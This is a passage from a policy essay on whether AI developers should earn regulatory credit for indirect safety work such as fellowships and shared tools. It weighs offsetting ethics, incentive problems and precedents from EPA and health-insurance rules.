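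1. The public faces risks from every developer's models.
2. Direct work at one developer lowers only the risk from that developer's models.
3. Indirect work can lower the risk from the others.
4. So a duty that counts only direct work leaves out much of what a developer could do to protect the public.

A small improvement at every developer can reduce total risk more than eliminating the risk at one. If five developers each have an independent 2 percent chance per year of releasing a model that causes a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 9.6 percent. If one developer reduces its own risk to zero, the total falls to 7.8 percent. If instead all five adopt a better method for detecting dangerous behaviour, and this lowers each developer's risk to 1.5 percent, the total falls to 7.3 percent.

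Developers with good intentions can still cause harm. Trout describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which a group of well-meaning actors with imperfect knowledge becomes more likely to do harm as it grows, because a single badly mistaken member can cause it. For example, a founder who sincerely believes that a new system is safe may release it when every competitor would have held back.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models developers racing under a common risk of disaster, and separates the effect of that risk from the effects of impatience and of the contest itself. It builds partly on a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which dividing the same resources among more developers shifts them towards speed. More developers could therefore mean both more chances for something to go wrong and less caution from each developer.

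A sceptic can accept all of this and still oppose credit. If each of the five developers does its own direct work, all the models get tested, and no developer needs to work on another's. The sceptic would therefore respond to the danger from the other four companies by regulating them rather than by asking less of the fifth.

That objection is convincing for companies that the law can reach, but the law can't reach everyone. SB 53 leaves out developers below its computing threshold, and a California regulator has little power over a laboratory abroad. Open-weight models are even harder to control, because people who download one can strip out its safeguards, and the original developer can no longer test or repair their copies. Somebody has to pay for defences against these risks in the outside world, such as screening orders of synthetic DNA. The shared-exposure argument is much stronger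 for funding such defences than for helping a well-funded competitor that already has its own duties.

Developers may have selfish reasons to pay for some indirect safety work even without credit. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, US nuclear operators realised that they were "hostages of each other", since an accident at one plant could ruin the reputation of them all. They created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, does research, collects good practice and gives operators report cards. Trout considers it an unusually effective case of self-regulation, helped by a federal regulator that can still revoke a plant's licence. But the operators acted only after an accident had frightened them, and Trout thinks that the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, is very far from being able to play a similar role. A supporter of credit could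 argue that it would get developers to act before a disaster happens.

### The supply of safety workers

1. Testing, securing and auditing models takes trained people, some of whom must be independent of the developer.
2. There are too few of them.
3. Fellowships, courses and grants produce more.
4. So credit for field-building would make more direct work possible later.

The AI safety field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, about 600 in technical work and 500 in other work such as governance and advocacy. The same author estimated 400 for 2022. Olson's opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026) suggests that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

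These numbers are rough. The 2025 analysis uses an intuitive guess for each organisation, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. It counts only 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, and it misses people who work on safety part of the time. Some of the growth since 2022 comes from including more organisations. One reader noticed repeated upward revisions to past figures and suggested that the true total might be 50 to 100 percent higher. Even then, the whole field would have had fewer people than many technology companies.

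The shortage of independent evaluators looks more serious. A developer can move its own engineers into safety work, as Anthropic has been doing, but they wouldn't be independent. The dataset lists three organisations whose main technical work is evaluating models: the UK AI Security Institute with 50 people, METR with 31 and Apollo Research with 19. Together they had 100 people in 2025, before Illinois passed a law requiring outside audits. Commercial auditors will presumably fill part of the gap.

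It is less obvious that fellowships are the best way to find more people. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) agrees that technical talent is the bottleneck, but considers hiring from IT consulting firms, some of which employ hundreds of thousands of people. The paper estimates how many research staff these firms have from LinkedIn CVs and tests their abilities in a multi-day work trial. If even a small fraction of consultants can do the work, hiring them would be faster than training newcomers.

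#### What happens to fellowship alumni

Most alumni of AI safety fellowships seem to stay in the field. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay reviewed 647 LinkedIn profiles of participants and alumni from nine fellowships and judged that around 80 percent of the alumni were working in AI safety. Clay calls the figure directional because it relied on AI tools and quick personal judgement, without a formal definition of AI safety work. The sample also includes only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field may be less likely to mention it.

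About 11 percent of the fellows went on to do another fellowship, so a regulator that gave credit for every fellow trained could count the same person twice. About 4.5 percent, or around 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies outside the explicit safety teams, and some of them may now be making models more powerful.

MATS, a research fellowship that places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round, received 123 responses to its alumni survey in the third quarter of 2025. In every group of alumni from the fourth round onwards, at least 83 percent of respondents are listed as working at an AI safety organisation. But the groups are small (4 to 20 people), and successful alumni were more likely to respond. The categories also overlap puzzlingly, with 94 percent of the most recent group listed at an AI safety organisation and 100 percent at a frontier lab. MATS itself treats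 the survey as upper-bound evidence of its impact.

Respondents were asked how the programme had helped them: 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Better skills plausibly add to what the field can do, but a stronger CV may only help one applicant get a job that another would have done equally well.

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. The field has received at least $70 million for such programmes. Thomas-Walters argues that a placement makes the field larger only if the fellow would not have got the job without the programme and the employer would not have found someone equally good.

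The difference can be large. Suppose 100 people complete a fellowship and 80 of them later work in AI safety. If 60 of the 80 would have got there anyway, the fellowship accounts for 20. If employers could have filled half of those 20 jobs with equally good candidates, the field has gained 10 people. The programme can truthfully advertise an 80 percent placement rate while its real contribution is one eighth of that. (These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be much better or worse.)

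Some evidence addresses what would have happened otherwise. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a 2024 survey, one respondent wrote that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. Apollo is one of the three evaluation organisations above, so this is an especially good example of field-building that makes direct work possible. Of the alumni surveyed, 78 percent said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but that figure combines two quite different answers. And 30 percent would have taken part without a stipend, which Thomas-Walters takes to mean that many were committed enough to enter the field on their own.

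*Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* tracks the careers of 101 participants in AI Safety Camp, a smaller programme that commissioned the study from outside researchers. The researchers also judged whether participants who did more safety research afterwards would have succeeded without the camp. This approach avoids the bias of self-selected survey answers, but the judgement is still a guess, and the researchers noted that the camp attracts people who are already interested.

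Thomas-Walters proposes a cheap improvement. Programmes score their applicants and reject most of them, so they could compare applicants just above the cutoff with those just below it, who should be about equally able. If many more of the accepted applicants were working full time on AI safety 18 months later, the programme would probably deserve the credit. Most programmes are too small to do this alone and would have to pool their data.

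#### Junior and senior people

Fellowships may also not be producing the people the field needs most. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from research fellowships in 2026, about twice the size of the field as counted in 2025. The same review found that the field is short of senior mentors, experienced operations staff and grantmakers. If so, another $30 million for junior fellowships could mostly increase competition for the same jobs, and the extra fellows would take up the time of senior researchers who could otherwise be testing models.

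Supporters of field-building can answer that a developer should then pay for what is scarce, such as salaries for senior researchers or new evaluation organisations, provided these stay independent of it. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to Thomas-Walters that the programme's main goal is to speed people into safety careers, and that it doesn't need to be the only way in. In a survey he cited, 10 percent of alumni said MATS had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and 14 percent said by one to six months. Six months is a long time in AI, so this seems a fair point, but speeding up careers would justify much less credit than the claim that each fellow is a new safety researcher.

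### From supporting indirect work to replacing direct work

A regulator that accepts all four arguments should want the $30 million fellowship programme to go ahead or, preferably, the $30 million to be spent on senior evaluators. It can have either alongside $300 million of direct work or $270 million, and most of the reasons for funding the programme apply equally in both cases.

The under-supply of indirect work doesn't justify requiring less direct work, because developers have too little reason to do that as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may lack sufficient incentive to invest in reducing them. Letting indirect work replace direct work would reduce one shortfall by enlarging the other. The argument from shared exposure shows that direct work at one company leaves other risks untouched, but not that the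 company is doing too much of it. The capacity argument is especially hard to reconcile with substitution, since evaluators are trained so that more models can be properly tested. A developer that skips tests this year to pay for that training reduces direct work now in the hope of more later, possibly at another company.

The case for substitution rests almost entirely on the efficiency argument, because it is the only one that compares the two kinds of work. To apply it, a regulator would need to know roughly how much risk the last $30 million of direct work removes, and how much the indirect project would remove after accounting for adoption and displacement. Nobody can currently estimate either amount with much confidence.

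The other arguments help more in one situation, when the developer will pay for the fellowships only in return for credit and no other funder will step in. The regulator then has to choose between $300 million of direct work alone and $270 million of direct work plus the fellowships, so the benefits of field-building count fully in favour of credit. But the developer has an incentive to say that it won't pay without credit, even if it would.

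## Arguments against crediting indirect work

Opponents of credit have five main objections. First, a developer owes its safety work to particular people, and helping others doesn't fulfil that obligation. Second, credit draws effort towards whatever is easiest to show. Third, companies will claim credit for things they already do. Fourth, researchers who depend on developers' money will judge developers gently. Fifth, a company that feels good about its contributions may behave worse elsewhere. Careful rules could largely answer the second, third and fourth objections. The first is harder to answer because it rules out credit altogether for some duties.

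### Duties to the people a system endangers

1. A developer's safety duty protects the people whom its own systems endanger.
2. The developer owes the duty to those people.
3. Helping someone else does not settle a debt to them.
4. Most indirect work helps someone else.
5. So indirect work cannot fulfil the duty, however much good it does.

Philosophers discuss this problem as moral offsetting, which means making up for a harmful act with a separate good one. Foerster's *Moral Offsetting* gives the example of Jeff, who eats meat but donates an extra $200 a year to animal charities because he has calculated that this prevents as much harm as his meals cause. That may sound reasonable. Offsetting is less appealing in John, Askell and Wilkinson's *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, where Marvin burns down a house with a family of six inside, then pays for fire safety in poor countries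 and prevents at least as many deaths. Both men prevent at least as much harm as they cause, so Marvin's donation must fail to excuse the fire for a reason other than the amount of harm it prevents.

John and colleagues sort offsets by whom they help. In their running example, Hiroki drops a brick above Gemma's foot. The table's last column adds AI equivalents.

| Whom the offset helps | What Hiroki does | What an AI developer might do |
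|---|---|---|
| The same person, before any harm | Catches the brick | Blocks a dangerous answer before anyone sees it |
| The same person, after the harm | Pays Gemma's hospital bills | Pays damages to people its model hurt |
| Other people facing a similar harm | Gives to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet | Gives a testing tool to a rival |
| Other people facing a different harm | Gives to UNICEF | Funds research on AI and wages |

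According to this argument, on standard theories that judge acts by more than their results, only catching the brick before it hits Gemma can make Hiroki's original act permissible. If it breaks her foot, he may still have to pay her hospital bills, but paying them doesn't mean he was allowed to break it.

#### Raising and lowering the same people's risk

AI safety duties mostly concern risks, where offsetting is easier to justify. Barry and Cullity (2021), in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, ask when a person can make a risky act permissible by pairing it with one that lowers risk. Their main example, which they return to in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset*, compares two boaters. Meg's motor boat puts toxin into a river above a town, but she also runs an extractor that removes the same amount from that river. Greg discharges the same amount but runs his extractor in a different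 river. Nobody downstream of Meg is more likely to be poisoned than if she had stayed at home. Greg has made one town safer and another less safe, and residents of the less safe town can still complain.

A developer that cuts back on testing how its chatbot treats distressed teenagers and funds biosecurity fellowships instead is in Greg's position. If a developer's model slightly raises the chance of an engineered pandemic, but the developer pays for enough DNA screening to bring the chance back down, its position seems closer to Meg's, because a pandemic threatens almost everyone. Premise 4 is therefore weaker for catastrophic risks than it first appears.

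Indirect work can also come too late. Barry and Cullity admit that people usually buy carbon offsets some time after they emit, but they think the delay does little harm. They start from an estimate that one person's lifetime emissions shorten other people's lives by about six months in total. Since the gas stays in the atmosphere for more than 1,000 years, a one-year delay in offsetting it does only about a thousandth of that harm, or about four hours of lost life. AI models are used for a much shorter time. If a model is in use for 18 months and a new fellow produces nothing useful for two years, the fellowship does nothing for the people whom that model endangered.

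#### Credit for other people's risks

Barry and Cullity also rule out two kinds of offset, even when the amounts balance. Berkey illustrates both with the river example in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks*. Suppose the town hires a man to extract 100 units of toxin, and he then goes boating and puts 100 units back. He already owed the town the extraction, so it can't justify his trip. (Foerster mentions a similar restriction, under which Jeff couldn't offset his meals by not murdering anyone.) Or suppose the man's neighbour Ned is about to go boating without an extractor. The man pays Ned to stay at home and takes his own boat out. The river is no dirtier than if Ned had gone, but the man has merely replaced Ned as the polluter.

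The rule against taking Ned's place would exclude a lot of indirect safety work. A free testing tool lowers risk mainly by making other developers' models safer, so it stops risks that those developers would have created. On Barry and Cullity's view, donating the tool may be excellent, but it doesn't permit the donor to run extra risks of its own.

Berkey thinks the rule is too strict. Imagine that the river already holds 1,000 units of toxin, and that the boater has these options:

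| What he does besides boating | Cost | Toxin left in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts 100 units while Ned goes boating | $100 | 1,100 |
| Pays Ned to stay at home | $50 | 1,100 |
| Pays Ned and extracts 50 units | $100 | 1,050 |

The town would much prefer the last option, yet Barry and Cullity's view forbids it and allows the first. Berkey proposes instead that the boater must spend at least what it would cost to remove his own toxin, and must choose whichever mix protects the town best. If no extractor exists, he must not go boating.

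This is probably the best philosophical case for credit, but it is hard to satisfy. A dollar-for-dollar spending duty meets the condition on cost, since $30 million of credit requires $30 million of spending. But the developer would also have to show that the fellowships protect the endangered people better than $30 million of testing would. If a developer couldn't make a model safe however much it spent, paying its competitors to be careful wouldn't justify releasing the model.

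#### Does risk matter, or only harm?

John and colleagues reject the idea that an offset succeeds whenever nobody's risk goes up. Their counterexample is Carolina, a mercenary who fires into the air so the bullets will fall on a crowd, then regrets it and throws her bulletproof vest to the people below. She doesn't know who will pick it up, so the vest returns everyone's risk of death to its original level, but she has still acted wrongly. The example is powerful, but Carolina intends to kill, unlike a developer that runs fewer tests.

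They also argue that accepting even one offset of this kind means accepting far too many. If a gift to strangers can make a small wrong permissible, then some larger gift should make a slightly worse wrong permissible, since a line between the two would be arbitrary. Repeating this step enough times leads to the conclusion that some gift could excuse Marvin's arson. The only way to avoid that conclusion is to accept a sharp cut-off between two nearly identical acts. This should trouble a regulator less than it troubles a philosopher, because laws often draw arbitrary lines, such as SB 53's computing threshold.

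People who care only about results can object more simply that Jeff could give the $200 and also skip the meat. Likewise, a developer could fund the fellowships without cutting its direct work. Foerster points out an exception for "actualist" theories, on which an act's rightness depends on what the person would in fact do otherwise. On these theories, Jeff's bargain is permissible if he really wouldn't donate without the meat, and the same reasoning applies to a developer that will fund fellowships only in return for credit. Some philosophers count this result against actualism, and it is awkward that the less willing people are to do good, the more they may get away with.

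Supporters of credit can also question whether a duty to particular people always comes first. In *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*, Berkey accepts that wrongdoers have special reasons to put things right with their victims, but argues that much greater good elsewhere can outweigh those reasons. However, the victims he considers have a weaker claim because they remain unjustly well off even after the wrong, and it would be strange to think of everyone exposed to a chatbot as unjustly well off.

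The objection therefore rules out any credit for indirect work when a duty protects identifiable users from a particular system. When a duty concerns catastrophic risk, the objection rules out credit for indirect work that comes too late or helps only other people, but leaves some room to credit defences that protect the same people at the same time.

#### The debate about donations

People on online AI safety forums have debated a similar question about individuals: whether employees or customers of AI companies can make up for their part in AI development by donating to safety groups. Some think the answer depends mostly on getting the numbers right. One estimate for chatbot subscribers came to an average of 87 cents in donations per dollar spent but a median of 6 cents, because a small chance of very great harm accounts for most of the average. A regulator could hardly set a rate for crediting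 indirect work from estimates that far apart.

Other participants reply that harm and help of this kind can't be measured in a common unit, or that the same reasoning would let people pay to commit crimes. Another objection is that employees who took their jobs because they believe their lab's safety work helps may be wrong, in which case donating to similar work adds to the mistake. The same applies to developers. If a developer's approach to safety is flawed, its models are most dangerous and a fellowship it funds to teach that approach is least useful.

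### Effort moves to what is easiest to show

1. A regulator can reward only work that it can observe.
2. Indirect projects produce things that are easy to observe, such as fellows, grants and published tools.
3. Some of the most valuable direct work produces little that outsiders can see.
4. A developer that gets equal credit for both will move effort towards the visible work.
5. So credit drives out some of the best direct work.

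*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard economic treatment of this problem. In its model, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure some of them much better than others. If the employer pays a bonus for a task that is easy to measure, the worker takes time away from the rest. Teachers paid by test results, for example, may drill students more and do less to encourage their curiosity. The model can explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when it has good measures of output and its workers respond strongly to bonuses. *Job Design and Incentives* (Balmaceda, 2011) studies a different remedy, which is to give each worker fewer tasks so that there is less to neglect.

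A small example shows how much a developer's safety work could suffer. A safety team has 100 staff-weeks and must earn 50 points from the regulator, which gives one point for each week of work it can verify. A week spent investigating strange behaviour in the developer's own model removes 3 units of expected harm, but only half of those weeks produce anything the regulator can verify. A week spent teaching outside researchers removes 1 unit, and the regulator can always verify it.

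| What counts | Weeks investigating | Weeks teaching | Points | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct work only | 100 | 0 | 50 | 300 |
| Both kinds equally | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

With credit, the company meets its target with half the staff time and removes a sixth of the harm. It can move the other 50 staff-weeks to product work. In the multitask model, the fact that fellowships are easy to count is a reason to be careful about crediting them.

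The best reply is that a duty limited to direct work has the same problem, because developers can already fill their reports with routine benchmark runs. If the team had been earning its 50 points from 50 weeks of these runs, with each week removing half a unit of harm, switching to teaching would raise the harm removed from 25 units to 50. Whether crediting indirect work does this kind of damage depends on which direct work the developer drops, and a regulator is unlikely to know that.

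The objection also depends on motivation. A fixed wage makes sense only if people do some useful work without a bonus, and Balmaceda finds that companies have less need to narrow jobs when workers have moral standards of their own. Many safety researchers would presumably keep investigating strange behaviour whatever the regulator counted, if their managers let them. The objection is therefore strongest for developers that treat the legal target as the whole job, and it only counts against giving credit carelessly. But a rule that protects direct work has to protect the part that is hard to see, which is difficult.

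### Paying for what companies already do

1. Credit lets a developer do less direct work.
2. This is worthwhile only if the public gets indirect work that it would not have had otherwise.
3. Developers already do indirect work for their own reasons, such as recruitment and reputation.
4. A regulator cannot see what a developer would have done without credit.
5. So some credit will reduce direct work and buy nothing.

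OpenAI's fellowship, its contribution to the Alignment Project and Thinking Machines Lab's research grants all began when no law offered credit for them. If a credit scheme were introduced, developers would probably first seek credit for programmes like these, perhaps renamed.

Whether credit lowers risk depends on the share of credited work that is additional. In the earlier example of a testing tool, $30 million of direct work removed 1 unit of expected harm, and the tool removed 0.4 units at each developer that used it. If a developer cuts its direct work by the full amount of the credit, credit lowers risk only if credited tools remove more than 1 unit each on average, counting tools that would have been built anyway as zero.

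| Developers using each tool | Harm removed by an additional tool | Share of credited tools that must be additional |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | More than 83% |
| 5 | 2.0 | More than 50% |
| 12 | 4.8 | More than 21% |

If each tool has three users, credit does harm even when four in five of the tools would not have been built without it. Credit does no net harm at twelve users per tool, even if most of the tools would have been built anyway. The additionality problem is therefore worst for projects that are only slightly better than the direct work they replace.

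India offers some evidence on how companies respond when a law sets a minimum for good works. Section 135 of its Companies Act of 2013 requires companies above certain size or profit thresholds to spend at least 2 percent of their net profit on corporate social responsibility or explain why they haven't. Dharmapala and Khanna (2018), in *The impact of mandated corporate social responsibility*, collected detailed spending data by hand for a subset of large companies. They found that companies that had been spending less than 2 percent increased their spending, but those that had been spending more than 2 percent cut back.

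Companies may have cut their spending because they had spent heavily to look generous and 2 percent now looked generous enough. Some of the fall could be chance, since a company that spends an unusually large amount in one year will often spend less in the next. The Indian rule requires spending but gives no credit, so it isn't evidence that companies relabel old projects. It does suggest that companies may not keep up voluntary spending above a legal minimum. A developer that now spends $400 million on its own models might gradually cut that towards a $300 million requirement, and cut further if credit lowered the requirement to $270 million.

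A partial reply comes from carbon offsetting. Barry and Cullity note that buyers of carbon offsets pay for trees that someone has already planted. The payment does nothing for those trees, but it encourages sellers to plant more. Similarly, credit for a tool that a developer released last year could persuade it and others to release more tools next year. The regulator would still give up direct work today for a future response of unknown size. Rules that test for additionality could remove the most obvious relabelling, so this is an objection to careless credit. It remains a weighty one as long as the tests depend on what developers say about their own plans.

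### Independence from developers

1. The public relies on outside experts to find out whether a developer's models are safe.
2. Credit would make more of those experts depend on developers' money.
3. People tend to judge those who pay them, or may soon employ them, more gently.
4. So credit would weaken the outside check on developers.

The field is small enough for one gift to change who funds it. At $300,000 a person, the $30 million in the opening example would pay the roughly 100 technical staff of the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research combined for a year. Even if the developer asked for nothing in return, the staff would know who funded them and when the grant was up for renewal, which could make them reluctant to criticize the developer.

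Developers also hire the experts themselves. Celia Ford describes the trend in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, a June 2026 issue of the newsletter Transformer. The economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas had recently left academic jobs for Google DeepMind and the Anthropic Institute, and two philosophy professors had joined DeepMind. The median US professor of philosophy, political science or economics earns between $80,000 and $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Ford compares this with the revolving door between regulators and the industries they oversee, and thinks even the prospect of such a job could affect what an expert is willing to say.

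That last point bears most on fellowships. A fellow who spends six months with mentors from OpenAI and hopes for a job there has a reason to soften criticism of OpenAI's models long before any offer arrives. Funders can also shape research by choosing which topics to support. A developer that pays for work on honesty in language models, but never for work on its own security failures, gets a more favorable literature even if every funded paper is rigorous.

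All this is plausible, but it rests on anecdotes and reasoning about incentives rather than measurements of how AI researchers treat their funders. Ford also acknowledges that academics have bad incentives of their own, and that people inside the leading AI companies have so far been surprisingly open, sometimes even about their employers' faults.

Supporters of credit can reply that developers' money makes evaluators dependent whether or not it earns credit, and that OpenAI's existing grants raise the same worry. Refusing credit would limit developers' share of the field's funding, but it might also leave fewer evaluators, and a slightly compromised evaluator may be better than none. Developers can also give through an intermediary, as OpenAI does with its contribution to the Alignment Project. Independence is therefore a good reason to refuse credit for grants to those who evaluate the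 developer, but a poor reason to refuse it for a public testing tool or DNA screening, which involve much less judging.

### Good deeds as an excuse

1. People who have done something good often feel entitled to behave a little worse afterwards.
2. Companies consist of people, and official credit would confirm that they had done something good.
3. So credit may lead developers to take risks that the duty does not cover.

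Moral licensing is the tendency of people who have done something good to feel freer to do something bad afterward. Psychologists have studied it mostly in individuals making small choices, and some attempts to repeat the experiments have failed, so it is a weak basis for predictions about AI companies.

Offsetting is an old idea. John and colleagues recall that until 1567 the Catholic Church sanctioned indulgences, which let sinners avoid punishment by donating or doing good deeds. The philosopher Amanda Askell, quoted in the blogger Scott Alexander's *Axiology, Morality, Law* (2017), gives two reasons to worry about offsetting in general. It weakens the social norm against doing the harm, and it is bad to become the kind of person who offsets. Both reasons apply to developers. If regulators accepted fellowships in place of tests, engineers might come to see skipping tests as normal, even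 in areas where no credit was available.

Developers could also take more risk without feeling that they had earned the right to. When an activity becomes safer, people often do more of it or do it less carefully, which economists call risk compensation. Training on human feedback made language models more reliable, which may have made companies more willing to release more powerful ones. If a shared tool makes every model somewhat safer, developers may likewise release models faster and offset part of the gain. But they would do so whether or not the tool was credited, and they would respond to direct safety work in the same way.

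Foerster gives the best reply to the licensing argument. People will give up only so much comfort and effort for the sake of morality. If Jeff finds donating easier than giving up meat, he has some effort left over for other good deeds, though nothing forces him to use it that way. Foerster therefore prefers "moral triaging", which means first doing whatever achieves the most good for the effort, while accepting that everything further down the list is still owed. A developer that triaged might fund the fellowships before running its least useful test, but it would accept that it still had to run the test.

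Moral licensing is the weakest of the five arguments against credit specifically. A company can feel virtuous about an entry in a public register as easily as about a reduced duty, so the effect, if it exists, is also an argument against recognition.

### Weak safety rules that backfire

A mathematical result shows that a safety rule can leave a product less safe than no rule at all. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer that makes a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, say into a medical chatbot. The developer first brings the model to a safety level β₀. The specialist then raises it to β₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. In the simplest version their profits are

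developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

where r is the revenue per unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of it, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety work for each company. With r, c₀ and c₁ all equal to 1 and an equal split of revenue, the equations give these results:

| Legal minimum | Developer's level β₀ | Final safety β₁ | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
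|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.38 for the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the developer and the specialist each do half of the safety work. Requiring only the specialist to meet a minimum safety level of 0.38 lowers final safety by about a quarter, even though the product was already safer than that minimum. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.38 whatever happens, so it stops paying for safety altogether, and the specialist does just enough to comply. When the law sets high enough minimums for both companies, safety doubles and both earn more, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

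Laufer and colleagues prove that, in the simple version of their model, there is always a minimum below the unregulated safety level that backfires, as long as both companies get part of the revenue. The proof assumes that safety is the product's only quality, that the cost of safety rises with the square of the effort, and that the minimum applies only to the specialist. It also assumes that the regulator measures safety perfectly and punishes violations strictly. In simulations that add performance as a second quality, the effect appears in many cases but not all.

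The model includes neither credit nor work outside the product, so the theorem doesn't show that credit backfires. The theorem also concerns a rule for specialists, whereas the laws discussed earlier put most of their duties on developers. But the same equations can be used to calculate the effect of lowering a developer's minimum. With a minimum of 0.5 for the developer and none for the specialist, final safety is 0.75. If credit for fellowships reduced the developer's minimum to 0.4, final safety would fall to 0.65, because the specialist adds 0.25 in either case and has no reason to make up the difference.

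## Eligibility rules for indirect work

A regulator that decides to credit some indirect work must say which projects qualify. Comparable schemes have relied mostly on four tests. The nexus test requires a link between the credited work and the risk the duty addresses. The definition test limits credit to listed kinds of spending. The additionality test requires that the work would not have happened without the credit, so that developers can't claim for old projects. The independence test keeps the money from buying favours or softening criticism. AI law doesn't yet apply these tests to indirect work, so the examples below come from pollution, health insurance, tax and fraud law.

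### Nexus in pollution settlements

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave a form of credit for decades. A company accused of breaking a pollution law could agree to a "supplemental environmental project", such as testing children near its plant for lead, and pay a smaller penalty in return. Giles (2015), in *Issuance of the 2015 Update to the 1998 U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, set out the rules. Suppose a factory has leaked solvent into a river. A project has a sufficient nexus if its design reduces any one of these:

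- the chance of similar violations, for instance through leak sensors at the company's other plants
- the harm to which the leak contributes, for instance by restoring a wetland downstream
- the overall risk to the people or places that the leak could affect, for instance by removing other pollutants from the same town's water

The link between the project and the leak is easier to show when the project helps the same site, the same ecosystem or the area within about 50 miles. Being nearby isn't enough, so donating playground equipment to the school next door wouldn't count. A promise to spend a set sum on a project to be chosen later wouldn't count either, because nobody can show how an undefined project relates to the leak.

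The policy also rules out general public education, contributions to environmental research at a college or university, and cash donations to anyone. The fellowship gift in the opening case would therefore not qualify. The ban on cash exists mainly because penalties belong to the US Treasury and a donation might look like a way of diverting them, not because donations are ineffective. An AI regulator under different budget rules could reasonably allow them.

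One permitted category comes close to indirect safety work. A company may train other firms in its industry, or give them technical help, if the training or help concerns the same requirements the company violated and the EPA has reason to believe it would significantly improve compliance in the industry.

The reduction in the penalty normally can't exceed 80 percent of the project's cost. Suppose the EPA would otherwise settle for $5 million, made up of the $1 million the company saved by breaking the law and $4 million for the seriousness of the violation. A $2 million project could lower the penalty by up to $1.6 million, to $3.4 million, so the company would spend $5.4 million in all. Even a much larger project couldn't bring the penalty in this case below $1.4 million, which is the $1 million saved plus a tenth of the $4 million.

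The company also still has to repair the leak, on the same schedule and to the same standard. The EPA's policy therefore reduces only the penalty, not the duty to make the repair. An AI developer that wants to run fewer tests in return for funding fellowships is asking for a reduction in the duty itself, which the EPA's policy does not allow.

Federal use of supplemental environmental projects (SEPs) has stopped for now. In *Reinforcing a “Compliance First” Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities* (December 2025), Pritzlaff told EPA staff that "no settlement shall include a SEP" until the agency issued further guidance. The agency does not seem to have issued any since, although its website still presents the 2015 policy. Republican lawmakers had criticised the projects as government handouts, according to E&E News' *Trump EPA preaches ‘compliance first.’ Does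 that mean enforcement last?*

States can still use supplemental environmental projects, according to Crowell & Moring's *Is There a Role Anymore for Supplemental Environmental Projects*. The federal government can still require mitigation projects, which repair the harm from a violation. Mitigation projects must be more closely linked to that harm than supplemental projects, and they do not reduce the penalty. The chemical company Chemours agreed to a $90 million mitigation programme in a June 2026 settlement, according to National Law Review's *EPA Announces $450 Million Settlement with PFAS Manufacturer* (2026).

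An AI regulator would have to judge nexus by whether the project addresses the same type of harm, protects the same people and takes effect while the model is in use. It couldn't use distance, because people everywhere can use the same model. If the duty is to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, paying for DNA screening could pass, while research on AI and wages would fail. The EPA's third option, reducing the public's overall risk, would be too loose here, since a developer could claim that almost any AI safety project does this.

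### Defining what counts, in health insurance

US health insurers must spend at least 80 percent of the premiums they collect from individuals and small employers on medical care and "quality improvement". For large employers the minimum is 85 percent. An insurer that spends less has to refund the difference to its customers. The share is called the medical loss ratio:

medical loss ratio = (claims + quality improvement) ÷ (premiums − taxes and fees)

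*Formula for calculating an issuer's medical loss ratio*, in the official online collection of US regulations (eCFR), defines the ratio's numerator. An insurer can use spending on quality improvement to meet the minimum ratio without paying more claims, much as an AI developer could use indirect work to meet a spending duty.

Suppose an insurer must spend at least 80 percent of its premiums on claims and quality improvement, and refund any shortfall. It has $1 billion in premiums after taxes and fees, pays $770 million in claims, and spends $10 million on nurses who help patients manage diabetes. Its ratio is 78 percent, so it owes $20 million in refunds. If it reclassifies $20 million of rent and advertising as quality improvement, its ratio rises to 80 percent and it owes no refunds, though no patient is healthier as a result.

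Some insurers did much the same. CMS, which enforces the ratio, explains in its *HHS Notice of Benefit and Payment Parameters for 2023 Final Rule* (2022) that some had added a portion of their overhead, marketing, office space and computer systems, including mainframes that mainly processed claims. Others had counted only direct costs, such as the salaries of staff who did the quality work. Myers and Stauffer's *Prohibited Costs in QIA* attributes the wide differences between insurers to unclear rules, which had put some insurers at a disadvantage.

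Since 2022, insurers have been able to count only spending "directly related" to improving care. The current version of eCFR's *Activities that improve health care quality* also excludes marketing, fraud prevention, work designed mainly to control costs and anything funded by someone else's grant. Anything not on its list of eligible activities doesn't count unless the health secretary approves it.

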